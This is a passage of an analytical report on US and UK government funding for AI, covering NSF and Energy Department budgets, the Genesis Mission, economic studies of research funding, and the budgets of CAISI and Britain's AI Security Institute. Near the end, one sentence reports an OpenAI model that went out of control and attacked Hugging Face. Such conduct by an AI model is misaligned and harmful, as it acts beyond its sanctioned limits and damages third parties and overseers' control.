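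The military also has trouble moving new weapons from successful prototypes to regular purchases. Research money pays for the prototype, but a service usually needs a purchasing budget, trained operators and spare parts before it can use the weapon widely. Suppose a drone passes its tests in November 2026. The president's request for fiscal 2028 is nearly finished by then, so the drone may have to wait for the 2029 request, and the money would arrive in October 2028 at the earliest. A stopgap funding bill could delay it further. The drone might be obsolete by then. Congress has created a fund to shorten the wait, and the House bill gives it $600 million, but that has to cover technologies of every kind.

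The Navy's carrier drones show how long the process can take. In 2013 the X-47B, an experimental drone built to explore the use of uncrewed combat aircraft at sea, landed on an aircraft carrier. The Navy later changed the follow-on program to produce a refueling aircraft, the MQ-25, whose main job will be to extend the range of the Navy's crewed fighters. The House's 2027 bill includes $771 million for three MQ-25s, 14 years after the X-47B's landing.

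## Civilian research agencies: moving money and researchers toward AI

The Pentagon asked for its AI money on top of a growing budget, but the civilian science agencies had to find theirs inside a shrinking one. For fiscal 2027, President Trump requested $3.96 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of university research in computer science and mathematics. NSF had received $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, so this would be a cut of 55 percent. (The request also included $900 million in mandatory money for an Antarctic research ship.)

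NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) makes AI and quantum research its two "Frontier Initiatives", with $655 million for AI and $231 million for quantum. NSF also promises to support the Genesis Mission, a White House program to use AI in scientific research, and proposes to close the directorate that funds the social sciences.

### AI's share of a smaller budget

AI did well in this request only compared with everything else. According to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing, the request would give every priority field, including AI, less than NSF's fiscal 2025 plan did. AAU, an association of research universities, called the cuts to the priority fields substantial.

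NSF's AI request is 3 percent above the $636 million the agency planned to spend on AI in fiscal 2024, but 6 percent below the $700 million a year given in AAU's *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026). If AI received about $700 million in fiscal 2026, the request would cut the rest of NSF's budget by 59 percent.

| | NSF total | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, planned | $9.06 billion | $636 million | 7.0% |
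| Fiscal 2027, requested | $3.96 billion | $655 million | 16.5% |
| Fiscal 2027, House committee | $7 billion | No published sum | 9.4% if AI got the requested amount |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate committee | $8.83 billion | No published sum | 7.4% if AI got the requested amount |

The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, mentions AI and quantum science as reasons for funding NSF but gives no amount for either. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, compares the House and Senate bills and also gives no AI amount for either. NSF has no single account for AI, and the $655 million is a count of AI work across all its directorates. Congress can therefore give NSF more than twice what the president requested without deciding anything about AI, and the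 agency's managers then choose how much of the extra money goes to AI.

The AI total may be unreliable. The fiscal 2026 request had the same total, $655.23 million, even though $15 million of that was for the social science directorate that NSF now plans to close. Officials may have moved the $15 million elsewhere or simply reused the number.

NSF's 2026 request would keep total AI spending stable but divide it differently among fields. Compared with the 2024 plan, AI spending in the computing directorate, which funds the people who study how AI systems work, would fall 17 percent, from $342 million to $285 million. Biology's would rise from $20 million to $50 million, and the main geoscience programs' from $2 million to $24 million. This looks like a shift from research on AI to research that uses AI, though biologists may also have relabeled work they were already doing.

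### What the Genesis Mission is

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to build a platform that connects the government's supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models on that data and, eventually, to run experiments automatically. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

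The first money came from the Energy Department, which announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, largely at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). A call for proposals worth $293 million followed in the spring. At the same time, agencies leading the AI work were facing large cuts (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The department received more than 5,000 applications and chose 278 (Dahlkamp, 2026, *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*).

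Like NSF's budget request, the Department of Energy's would cut research funding while putting money into AI. Its Office of Science, which pays for most of the department's basic research, would lose 13 percent of its budget. Infrastructure and climate money from the Biden years would fund a new Office of AI and Quantum, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026).

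### Whether the $5 billion is new money

On 22 July 2026 the White House announced that Genesis would expand to other agencies. Its announcement, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), describes "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" but doesn't divide the sum by agency or year. Some agencies announced their own shares that week. The figures below come from the American Institute of Physics (AIP) newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) and from Skinner, who writes for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows research policy.

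| Agency | Amount | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 money that Congress hadn't appropriated |
| NSF | $400 million | 20 automated laboratories, over four years |
| Energy | Over $250 million | The 278 projects |
| Defense | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 money |
| NSF | $100 million | A call for proposals to build datasets for AI |
| NASA | Over $100 million | An estimate for "the next few years" |
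| NSF | $83 million | Data centers for researchers and planning grants |

These add up to about $2.4 billion, roughly half of the pledge. More than half of that $2.4 billion depended on a defense bill that hadn't passed by early December. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) promised to take part but named no sum, so it may account for some of the rest of the pledge.

The 278 Energy Department projects would share about $300 million, judging by AIP's report that the largest award, $60 million over three years, is about a fifth of the total. Skinner reports that they would share "up to $5 billion", which is almost certainly a mix-up with the government-wide pledge.

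Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the pledge to the House Science Committee the same day. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he said the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether any of the $5 billion came from money Congress had appropriated to NSF. Kratsios said he wasn't familiar with the details and referred her to the agency, according to a letter to him from the House Science Committee Democrats (2026).

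Most of the pledge therefore seems to be a plan for using existing budgets and those the administration hoped to get. Some of the money around Genesis is new. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and gave its nuclear weapons agency $115 million for AI work. In the autumn, 11 companies also pledged $2.4 billion to the department's part of Genesis, including $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the University of Washington. But companies can contribute free computing time or AI use, which they price themselves.

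### Holding money back

Congress had already rejected this cut once. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* explains that the request for fiscal 2026 was also about $3.9 billion and favored AI and quantum research. Congress enacted 2.2 times as much, the same multiple as for NIST. But the administration still runs the agency that spends the money.

A 1974 law lets a president propose canceling money and hold it for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. If the president sends the proposal just before the fiscal year ends, the money can expire before Congress acts. This is called a pocket rescission, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, considers it illegal. The administration used one to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid in 2025, and in late September 2026 it announced another for $810 million for health and education.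 Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called any such effort without congressional approval "a clear violation of the law".

Money in NSF's main research account lasts two years, so a pocket rescission wouldn't have worked on it. But officials can hold part of that money centrally during the first year instead of passing it to the directorates. Because it doesn't expire in September, they can spend it the next year on a different program in the same account, without a vote in Congress.

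In fiscal 2026, $1 billion of NSF's budget sat in a central account that its ordinary grant programs couldn't use, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Nature*. An unnamed employee said most of the money was for Grand Research Challenges, a White House project covering fields such as advanced materials and AI. By October, the *New York Times* put the total withheld over the year at $1.4 billion, about a fifth of the main research budget, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

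NSF expected to make about 6,100 new grants in fiscal 2026, 46 percent fewer than its average for 2021 to 2024 and the fewest since the early 1980s. Withholding explains only part of the drop. NSF used to pay many grants in yearly installments, but it now pays most new ones in full at the start. For example, an agency with $100 million a year might make 100 new five-year grants annually, each paying $200,000 a year. If it switches to paying the full $1 million up front, it still owes $80 million on older grants in the first year, so it can afford only 20 new ones. The number of new grants returns to 100 over the next four years, while total spending stays at $100 million a year.

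Dollars are therefore the better measure, and they fell too. By mid-September NSF had committed $6.3 billion, down 22 percent from $8.1 billion at the same point a year earlier (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*), while its appropriation had fallen by 3 percent. In June, Republicans on the House Science Committee had said that NSF's total funding for the year was "very commensurate" with earlier years (Zhang, 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*), a claim that was hard to maintain by September.

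It is less clear how much of the withheld money will reach AI. In June, *Science* reported that some programs had lost 20 to 30 percent of their budgets. Its sources suspected that the money was for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion plan to give perhaps six teams up to $300 million each over six years (reposted as *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*). The later reports pointed to Grand Research Challenges instead, though both could be true. The first two Grand Research Challenges competitions, which NSF opened in the autumn, were worth $33 million each, together about 7 percent of the $1 billion.

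NSF's social science directorate shows how far an administration can get this way. Congress hadn't agreed to close it, but by August it had made only 84 new grants, about 11 percent of its usual number. Most were in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, and none were in sociology, economics, political science, archaeology or geography.

Researchers who test theories of budget change usually look for sudden jumps in the money Congress grants, and NSF's funding from Congress changed little that year. The large changes came afterward, inside the agency, where they did not need approval from both chambers.

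### The Senate's countermeasures

Congress's instructions for fiscal 2026 barred NSF from cutting any directorate more than 5 percent below its fiscal 2024 level. The biology directorate still lost $200 million, according to Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%*.

For fiscal 2027, the Senate committee has added more instructions. It objects to NSF's failure to follow the 5 percent limit, rejects the closure of the social science directorate, and tells the agency to announce funding competitions on time. It also requires more reporting on spending plans, so that legislators learn of a delay before the year is nearly over. The House bill has fewer protections. It doesn't mention the proposed closure and leaves NSF more freedom to divide its money.

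The stopgap funding law of September 2026 already blocks a rule proposed by the White House budget office that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research proposals receive money. The block lasts only as long as the stopgap.

Agencies usually follow such instructions because Congress could cut their appropriation the next year. That threat is weaker when the White House wants to halve the agency's budget anyway and can dismiss its leaders. In April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which governs NSF, and the agency has had no confirmed director since April 2025. Widder argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that the appropriations committees never stopped defending NSF, even as its standing in the executive branch collapsed. The 2026 grants suggest that a supportive committee is much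 better at protecting an agency's total budget than the individual programs within it.

### The $32 billion goal

Five years earlier, the aim had been to expand AI research without cutting anything else. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. It recommended doubling non-defense AI research funding every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. A bipartisan group of senators endorsed the $32 billion figure in May 2024.

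Federal spending fell far short of the commission's goals. For fiscal 2024, when the commission wanted $8 billion, the NITRD tally lists $3.91 billion, or about $3.1 billion without defense research. For fiscal 2025, when the goal was $16 billion, the estimate is $4.19 billion including defense. The president requested $2.82 billion for fiscal 2026, but Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed that year (Zhang, 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump’s proposed cuts*), so the final figure is probably closer to $4 billion, an eighth of that year's goal. Adding the entire $5 billion Genesis pledge would bring the total to less than a third of the goal, even if the pledge were all non-defense money for a single year, which it isn't.

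A recommendation is not binding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 went further by authorizing $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, but an authorization does not provide money either, and the president requested about a fifth of that amount.

It's also unclear what $32 billion would have bought. Spending would have grown sixteenfold in four years, which is less time than it takes to train a new researcher, since a doctorate alone takes about five years.

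### Whether researchers change direction

A government that wants more work on a topic can offer money for it and wait for applications. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how well this works in biomedicine. NIH lets most scientists propose whatever they like, but it also runs competitions with money reserved for particular topics. Myers compared the text of the competitions' announcements with scientists' earlier work to measure how much each scientist would have to change topic, and then looked at who applied.

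Scientists mostly entered competitions close to their existing work. More money drew scientists whose work was less related, but it took a lot of extra funding to get someone to change topic even slightly. Changing direction can mean learning new methods, replacing equipment and giving up a head start over rivals. Myers also found that the targeted competitions seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the funder's added cost.

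New research money can also go into higher pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used US household surveys to compare the earnings of scientists and engineers with changes in federal research spending. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of trained people can't grow quickly, so employers who suddenly have more money bid up the pay of those already trained. Earnings rose most in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

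Suppose research budgets grow by 10 percent and pay rises by 3 percent as a result. Employers can afford only 6.8 percent more researchers (1.10 divided by 1.03). Someone who assumed that 10 percent more money meant 10 percent more research would overestimate the increase by almost half. Companies that get no federal money have to pay the higher salaries too, so they may do less research.

### The NIH doubling

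Congress raised the NIH budget from about $13.6 billion in fiscal 1998 to about $27 billion in fiscal 2003. The budget then grew more slowly than prices. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen studied this episode in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) and found that the rapid growth and the slowdown after it caused serious problems for researchers, especially young ones.

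During the boom, universities built laboratories and hired staff, and laboratories took on more students and junior researchers, who later needed grants of their own. Applications kept rising after the money stopped growing, and the share NIH funded fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to about 20 percent in 2006.

Multiyear grants make the squeeze worse. Suppose an agency supports 400 four-year grants, so it makes 100 new ones each year. Its budget then doubles by growing 15 percent a year for five years, and the agency spends all the growth on new grants. In the fifth year it makes 265. If the budget then stays flat, most of it is already committed to earlier grants, and the agency can make only 169 new ones the next year, a drop of 36 percent.

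The NIH doubling is one case without a comparison group, so it can't show exactly how much of the trouble came from how fast the budget grew, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on NIH. Freeman and Van Reenen thought funders should favor younger researchers more, because what people learn from doing research lasts for the rest of their careers.

NSF's cutbacks in 2026 may have a similar effect without a boom beforehand. Marcel Agüeros, president of the American Astronomical Society, told Zhang that ordinary NSF grants mainly pay junior researchers. Astronomy grants had fallen by half from their recent average. An AI program that takes its money from astronomy may therefore push some people out of research altogether, and Myers's results suggest that few would find it easy to switch to AI.

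### Whether companies follow

Public money can also change how companies spend their own money. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and Van Reenen tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. Governments may give research money to industries that are already growing, which would make the money look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, the researchers used changes in defense research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects.

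A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by about 5 to 6 percent. The 2019 version of the paper estimated 4.3 percent. Companies also employed more researchers, so higher pay doesn't fully explain the increase. This is more encouraging than Goolsbee's result, but the two are compatible. Pay may rise first, while firms compete for the people available, and employment may rise later, once others have trained or moved into the field. If the finding applies to AI, a large Pentagon program would also increase private AI research, and the gap between total capability and safety spending would grow by more than the federal budget shows.

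Government purchases can affect which products companies make. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial recognition firms in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). A firm that works for the police may get large amounts of surveillance video to train its software. The researchers compared firms that had contracts with police agencies with many cameras to firms whose agencies had few, before and after each contract began. The firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. The comparison helps rule out the possibility that any government contract would have had the same effect, or that better firms won more contracts.

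The same researchers and Andrew Kao found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that firms produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning a facial recognition contract than before it. Local governments tended to buy more facial recognition technology after political unrest. Their wish to control protests thus helped build an industry that also sells to shops and banks.

### A sudden increase in AI safety research

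None of these studies is about AI safety research, so applying them to it is an inference. But the field has few experienced specialists, and AI companies pay them far more than a university or government laboratory can. In Goolsbee's account, these same features made money less effective.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI safety researchers, 100 paid with public money and 900 paid by companies, all earning the same. Suppose also that a 1 percent rise in pay increases the number of researchers by about 1 percent. If the government doubles its spending and companies keep theirs fixed, pay rises by about 5 percent. Public programs then employ 191 researchers and companies employ 858. Of the 91 researchers the public programs gain, 49 are new to the field and 42 would otherwise have worked on safety at a company.

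The 42 aren't necessarily wasted. Someone who leaves a company for a public laboratory can test several companies' systems and publish results an employer might prefer to keep private. But a budget report would show public safety research growing by 100 percent even though the number of safety researchers grew by only 5 percent. The example also assumes equal pay. Without it, public employers would probably struggle to hire at all and would have to attract people with something else, such as independence or access to secret information.

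Myers's results suggest that researchers in nearby fields, such as computer security, statistics and the study of how AI models work internally, would cost the least to recruit. The results also suggest a risk that researchers will relabel their existing work in the funder's terms, because that is easier than changing direction.

It is uncertain whether companies would add their own money to publicly funded safety research, as they did after defense research increases. A company can reuse what it learns from building a weapon or a camera system, but it may gain less from a public test that finds fault with its product. The Chinese contracts suggest a different approach, in which a government that buys a lot of AI asks its suppliers for better testing tools or more reliable systems. Suppliers could then sell the same tools to hospitals and banks. This would pay for some safety work from the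 much larger capability budget.

The speed of a funding increase would matter as much as its size. A safety program that grew by 30 percent a year would be 3.7 times as large after five years, about the time it takes to train a doctoral student. A program that quadrupled at once and lost its funding two years later would mostly raise the pay of people already in the field, and its first students would need new funding before they finished their degrees.

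## AI safety institutes and safety research

Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same amount as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period, the center had three names, several directors and a growing list of duties, but it did not grow quickly enough to cause a hiring boom.

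### The American center's budget

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during Britain's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Fiscal 2024 had already begun, so the institute had no money of its own until Congress finished that year's spending bill in March 2024. The administration then requested nearly $50 million more for fiscal 2025. Congress never passed a regular bill for that year, and the full-year stopgap left the institute with $10 million.

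In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on security threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to evaluate foreign AI systems. He also wanted it to defend American companies against foreign rules he considered burdensome. Companies could still choose whether to let the center test their models.

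| Fiscal year and stage | The center | All of NIST's AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $10 million | $51 million |
| 2026, enacted, in Congress's instructions | Up to $10 million | At least $55 million |
| 2026, enacted, as NIST counts it | $11 million | $56 million |
| 2027, requested | $27 million or $28 million | $73 million |

NIST's figures for fiscal 2026 are $1 million higher than Congress's in both columns. NIST's $56 million total is consistent with Congress's minimum of $55 million. The center's $11 million is harder to reconcile, because Congress provided "up to" $10 million. But the instructions, as Federal Budget IQ quotes them, provide that money "to expand on" NIST's AI efforts through the center. NIST may have added it to about $1 million that it was already spending there, although this is a guess.

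The two figures for the 2027 request differ because NIST's budget submission adds only the $16 million program change to the center's $11 million, while the slides by Gates and Szakal also add the roughly $1 million for rising costs across all of NIST's AI work. The request would multiply the center's budget by 2.5 to 2.8, depending on the figures used.

Congress hadn't settled the amount by early December. House appropriators would give NIST around $1 billion without earmarks, a cut of $160 million (McKenzie, 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.1 billion. Neither total shows what the center would get. The House bill leaves little room for an increase, because it gives NIST's laboratory programs, which include the center, slightly less than the president requested. To give AI the full $73 million,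 House appropriators would have to cut the other laboratories even more than the president proposed.

### What the increase would buy

The center's increase was the only program increase in NIST's 2027 request. The other research programs would lose a combined $145 million compared with what they need to continue unchanged. Biotechnology would lose 35 percent, quantum research 32 percent, and cybersecurity and privacy 5 percent. The center's $16 million increase equals 11 percent of those losses, so most of the money cut from the other programs would leave NIST rather than move to AI testing.

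The increase would pay for 34 new positions, including AI evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive hacking. NIST would spend about $5.1 million on their pay and benefits in the first year, assuming that a quarter of the staff time goes unfilled while it hires. The rest of the increase would go to research contracts, equipment, computing services and other costs. The full increase comes to about $472,000 per new position. At the same ratio, the center's $11 million base would support about 23 people.

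NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing and $5 million on research and published evaluations. It describes the research and evaluations as promoting frontier AI "that protects free speech and American values". It also wants the center to speed up the adoption of American AI and analyze Chinese models. Some of this work would reveal dangers, but some is closer to trade promotion, so even the center's budget isn't purely safety spending.

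NIST chose to measure the center's results by the number of evaluation reports it publishes. With the extra money, the center would publish eight reports in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five. From 2029, the budget works out to about $2.2 million per report with or without the extra money. Counting reports is a crude measure, since a good evaluation of one dangerous model could be worth more than ten routine ones, and some of the center's work can't be made public.

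### A center without a permanent director

In the same month that NIST sent this request to Congress, the center got a new director, who was fired within days. A November Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), described the firing and what followed. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director.

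By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The administration had just asked for money to double the number of published reports. Stopping publication weakened that request and left legislators with less evidence of what their $10 million was buying.

In the autumn the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is part of the Commerce Department. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the center.

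Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others think working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

An office can gain money and lose the freedom to publish unwelcome results, and its larger budget would then look like evidence of growing concern about safety. But the White House can only request a larger appropriation, and it had sent Congress its fiscal 2027 request long before the new arrangement. The first request the arrangement could affect is for fiscal 2028, which will reach Congress in 2027 at the earliest.

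The reports had stopped by August, before the center's staff began reporting to the White House, so that arrangement is unlikely to explain the halt. The April firing and the halt in publication suggest that the center had little independence even before then. The arrangement is informal and has no basis in law, so a later administration could easily end it.

### Britain's larger institute

In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million for a task force on advanced AI models. The United States announced a safety institute half a year later. The British task force became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government promised to hold the institute's yearly funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

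After winning the July 2024 election, Labour kept Britain's AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American center also dropped "safety" from its name. The 2025 spending review then gave the institute about £240 million. The institute has put its funding at £66 million a year, or roughly $85 million. That agrees with the Associated Press's estimate that the American center gets about an eighth as much.

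The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has offered senior researchers up to about £145,000 ($190,000) a year, while the highest salary among NIST's 34 planned positions is $169,279. The pay gap is therefore much smaller than the budget gap, and both governments offer far less than a leading AI company can. The British institute can also use public supercomputers that its own budget doesn't fund, so comparing budgets probably understates its advantage.

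Canada's spending is closer to the American level. In 2024, the country announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, or about US$7 million a year. That is about 17 cents per resident a year, compared with 3 cents in the United States and more than a dollar in Britain. Testing a model costs the same in a small country as in a large one, so spending per resident is a poor guide to how much testing a country needs. But it does show that the United States could afford to spend more.

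In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government, which was short of money, cut planned capability spending but kept the AI Safety Institute. It shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It did not make these cuts to fund safety work, and it revived the supercomputer the next year.

### Grants for safety research

Testing offices employ their own staff, but much of the research on making AI reliable and controllable happens in universities. Governments have funded some of this research through competitions reserved for the subject.

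NSF and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in 2023. The program was to award $20 million over two years for research on AI systems that stay safe in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. The first round gave about $10.9 million to 11 projects. NSF planned only two rounds and didn't make the program annual. At about $10 million a year, the program equaled 1.6 percent of the $636 million that NSF planned to spend on AI in fiscal 2024.

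That share leaves out relevant work that NSF funds under other names. In 2023, for example, NSF and NIST committed $20 million over five years to an institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland. A broad count of NSF's safety research would include at least part of that money, along with grants on computer security and on how AI models reach their answers.

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million. It offers researchers up to £1 million each, and some also receive free computing time. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million and supported about 60 projects in eight countries, and the institute planned a second round. About £5.6 million came from OpenAI, and other companies, charities and governments also contributed, so only part of the fund is British public money. The project shows one way to get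 companies to pay for safety research without letting them choose the researchers who examine their products.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds risky research, put £59 million into a program called Safeguarded AI in 2024. Its researchers want to use AI in areas such as power grids without having to trust the AI. A user would supply a mathematical model of the system and a list of things that must never happen. An AI would then propose a way to run the system and a proof that none of those things would happen, and much simpler software would check the proof. The proof covers only what is in the model, which might leave out the event that causes an accident. The program was meant to last several years, long enough to train researchers, but ARIA designs its programs to be temporary.

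The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded related work for longer. Its Assured Autonomy program, announced in 2017, looked for ways to guarantee that learning systems in vehicles behave safely. A later program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, developed defenses against inputs designed to fool an AI system, such as a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign. In 2024 DARPA started AI Quantified, which seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and can't do. DARPA has kept funding the subject, but it usually ends a program after about four years and starts another on a different question, so researchers who rely on one program will need other money when it ends.

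This defense research is hard to total because the government's tally of AI research has no separate line for safety. Much of the work also serves capability. For example, research that makes a drone's camera harder for enemies to fool lets the military use the drone more widely and makes it less likely to attack the wrong target.

The programs differ more in what happens when they end than in size. When a grant program with a fixed end date expires, officials have no existing budget to defend the next year, so its supporters have to secure the full amount again. A permanent institute supports the Alignment Project and can seek new partners and run another round.

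### Whether the offices asked for more

U.S. presidents of different parties requested more money for the center, one for fiscal 2025 and the other for fiscal 2027. These requests are weak evidence of an ambitious agency. NIST's original requests to the Commerce Department and the White House aren't public, and the center was losing directors in 2026, which left it with little bargaining power. The White House's AI plan had also given the center new tasks in 2025, and a president who wanted those tasks done had his own reason to ask for the money.

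Legislators sometimes wanted to spend more than the administration did. In June 2026 the House Science Committee considered a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the center. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because, he told colleagues, nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, said the funding should perhaps be higher than the amounts in the proposed amendments. This differs from Niskanen's theory, in which an agency pushes for money and a passive legislature grants it, because the legislators who know the center best were themselves pushing for more. Their committee can't appropriate money, however.

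At the same session, the House Science Committee voted by voice vote to have the center assess progress in autonomous AI research, in which AI systems help develop other AI systems, according to its record of the markup. The committee added no funding for the task.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". He didn't name a sum, and the budget request had already gone to Congress three months earlier.

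### The first budget and the later ones

Incrementalism fits the budgets in both countries well. The American center's funding stayed at its initial $10 million for three years, without even the small yearly increase that the theory predicts. In fiscal 2025, the stopgap kept funding at the previous year's level, although the request was for several times as much. For fiscal 2026, Congress wrote a new bill and NIST's AI line grew by $5 million, but the committees again wrote "up to" $10 million for the center. The center therefore got none of the growth by the committees' count, and at most $1 million by NIST's.

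Britain's institute has also stayed near its starting budget, which was high. Sunak promised to keep the 2024–25 amount, which made it almost a textbook example of a base. The British budget is about eight times the American one mainly because it started so much larger. Two offices are too few to prove that first budgets matter this much. Still, both kept much the same funding through a change of governing party and a change of name, even though neither had its own law to protect it.

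If Congress granted the full 2027 request, the American case would no longer fit the theory. A 150 percent rise in one year would count as a punctuation by almost any definition, even though the amount is tiny by federal standards. For now, the stopgap laws are holding back that increase. At a rate of $10 million a year, the center would get about $4.7 million for the 170 days from 1 October to 19 March and would have to delay most of the new hiring.

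### Alarming events

Punctuated equilibrium predicts that a frightening event can bring an issue to the attention of people who normally ignore it, and several such events occurred in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had become much better at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own, and that the government was largely unprepared. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next day, Obernolte cited the attack as a reason to fund the center.

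Attention to AI safety rose. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety agreement, and later commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. By early December this attention had not led to a larger appropriation for the center. The one large funding request came in April, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

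Such a delay is consistent with the theory, because resistance grows as a proposal moves from a speech to a law. Praising the center at a hearing is easy, but a larger appropriation has to get through two committees and both chambers, and an unrelated dispute over the whole federal budget is currently holding it up. The final bill for 2027 will be a better test. If it leaves the center near $10 million after a year like this one, resistance will be a poor explanation, and it will be more likely that appropriators don't value the work very highly.

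Britain reacted faster. Its £100 million came soon after ChatGPT showed millions of people what AI could do, and before any accident. The prime minister took a personal interest. He needed the Treasury's agreement but not that of a separately elected legislature, so a few people who were alarmed about AI could secure funding within months.

Britain may also have had more to gain from a testing institute than the United States did. Most leading models come from American companies, so British officials had few other ways to influence how companies build them. A respected institute gave officials early access to the models and gave companies a reason to listen to them. The United States can already regulate those companies if it chooses, and it has more reason to worry that tests might slow its own industry. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the two countries also have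 different budget procedures, and one comparison can't separate the two causes.

### The case that safety is underfunded

IFP estimated that the tasks the administration had given the center would cost up to $84 million a year, eight times what Congress provides. The four main groups of tasks would cost $52 million.

| Task | IFP's estimate |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
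| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Computing, contracts and other staff | Up to $32 million |

Even the 2027 request would cover only a third of the full estimate. The estimate is close to Obernolte's $100 million and to the British institute's actual budget. Cybersecurity Dive also reports on a House bill that would authorize $300 million over three years. These figures aren't independent, because people who work on AI policy read one another's reports and the British budget is an obvious reference point for all of them.

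IFP is also an advocate. It was one of 26 advocacy groups, universities, companies and trade associations that signed an April 2026 letter, posted by ARI (2026), asking House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and the center. The letter didn't propose an amount. No leading AI developer signed, though OpenAI separately asked policymakers to give the center more money.

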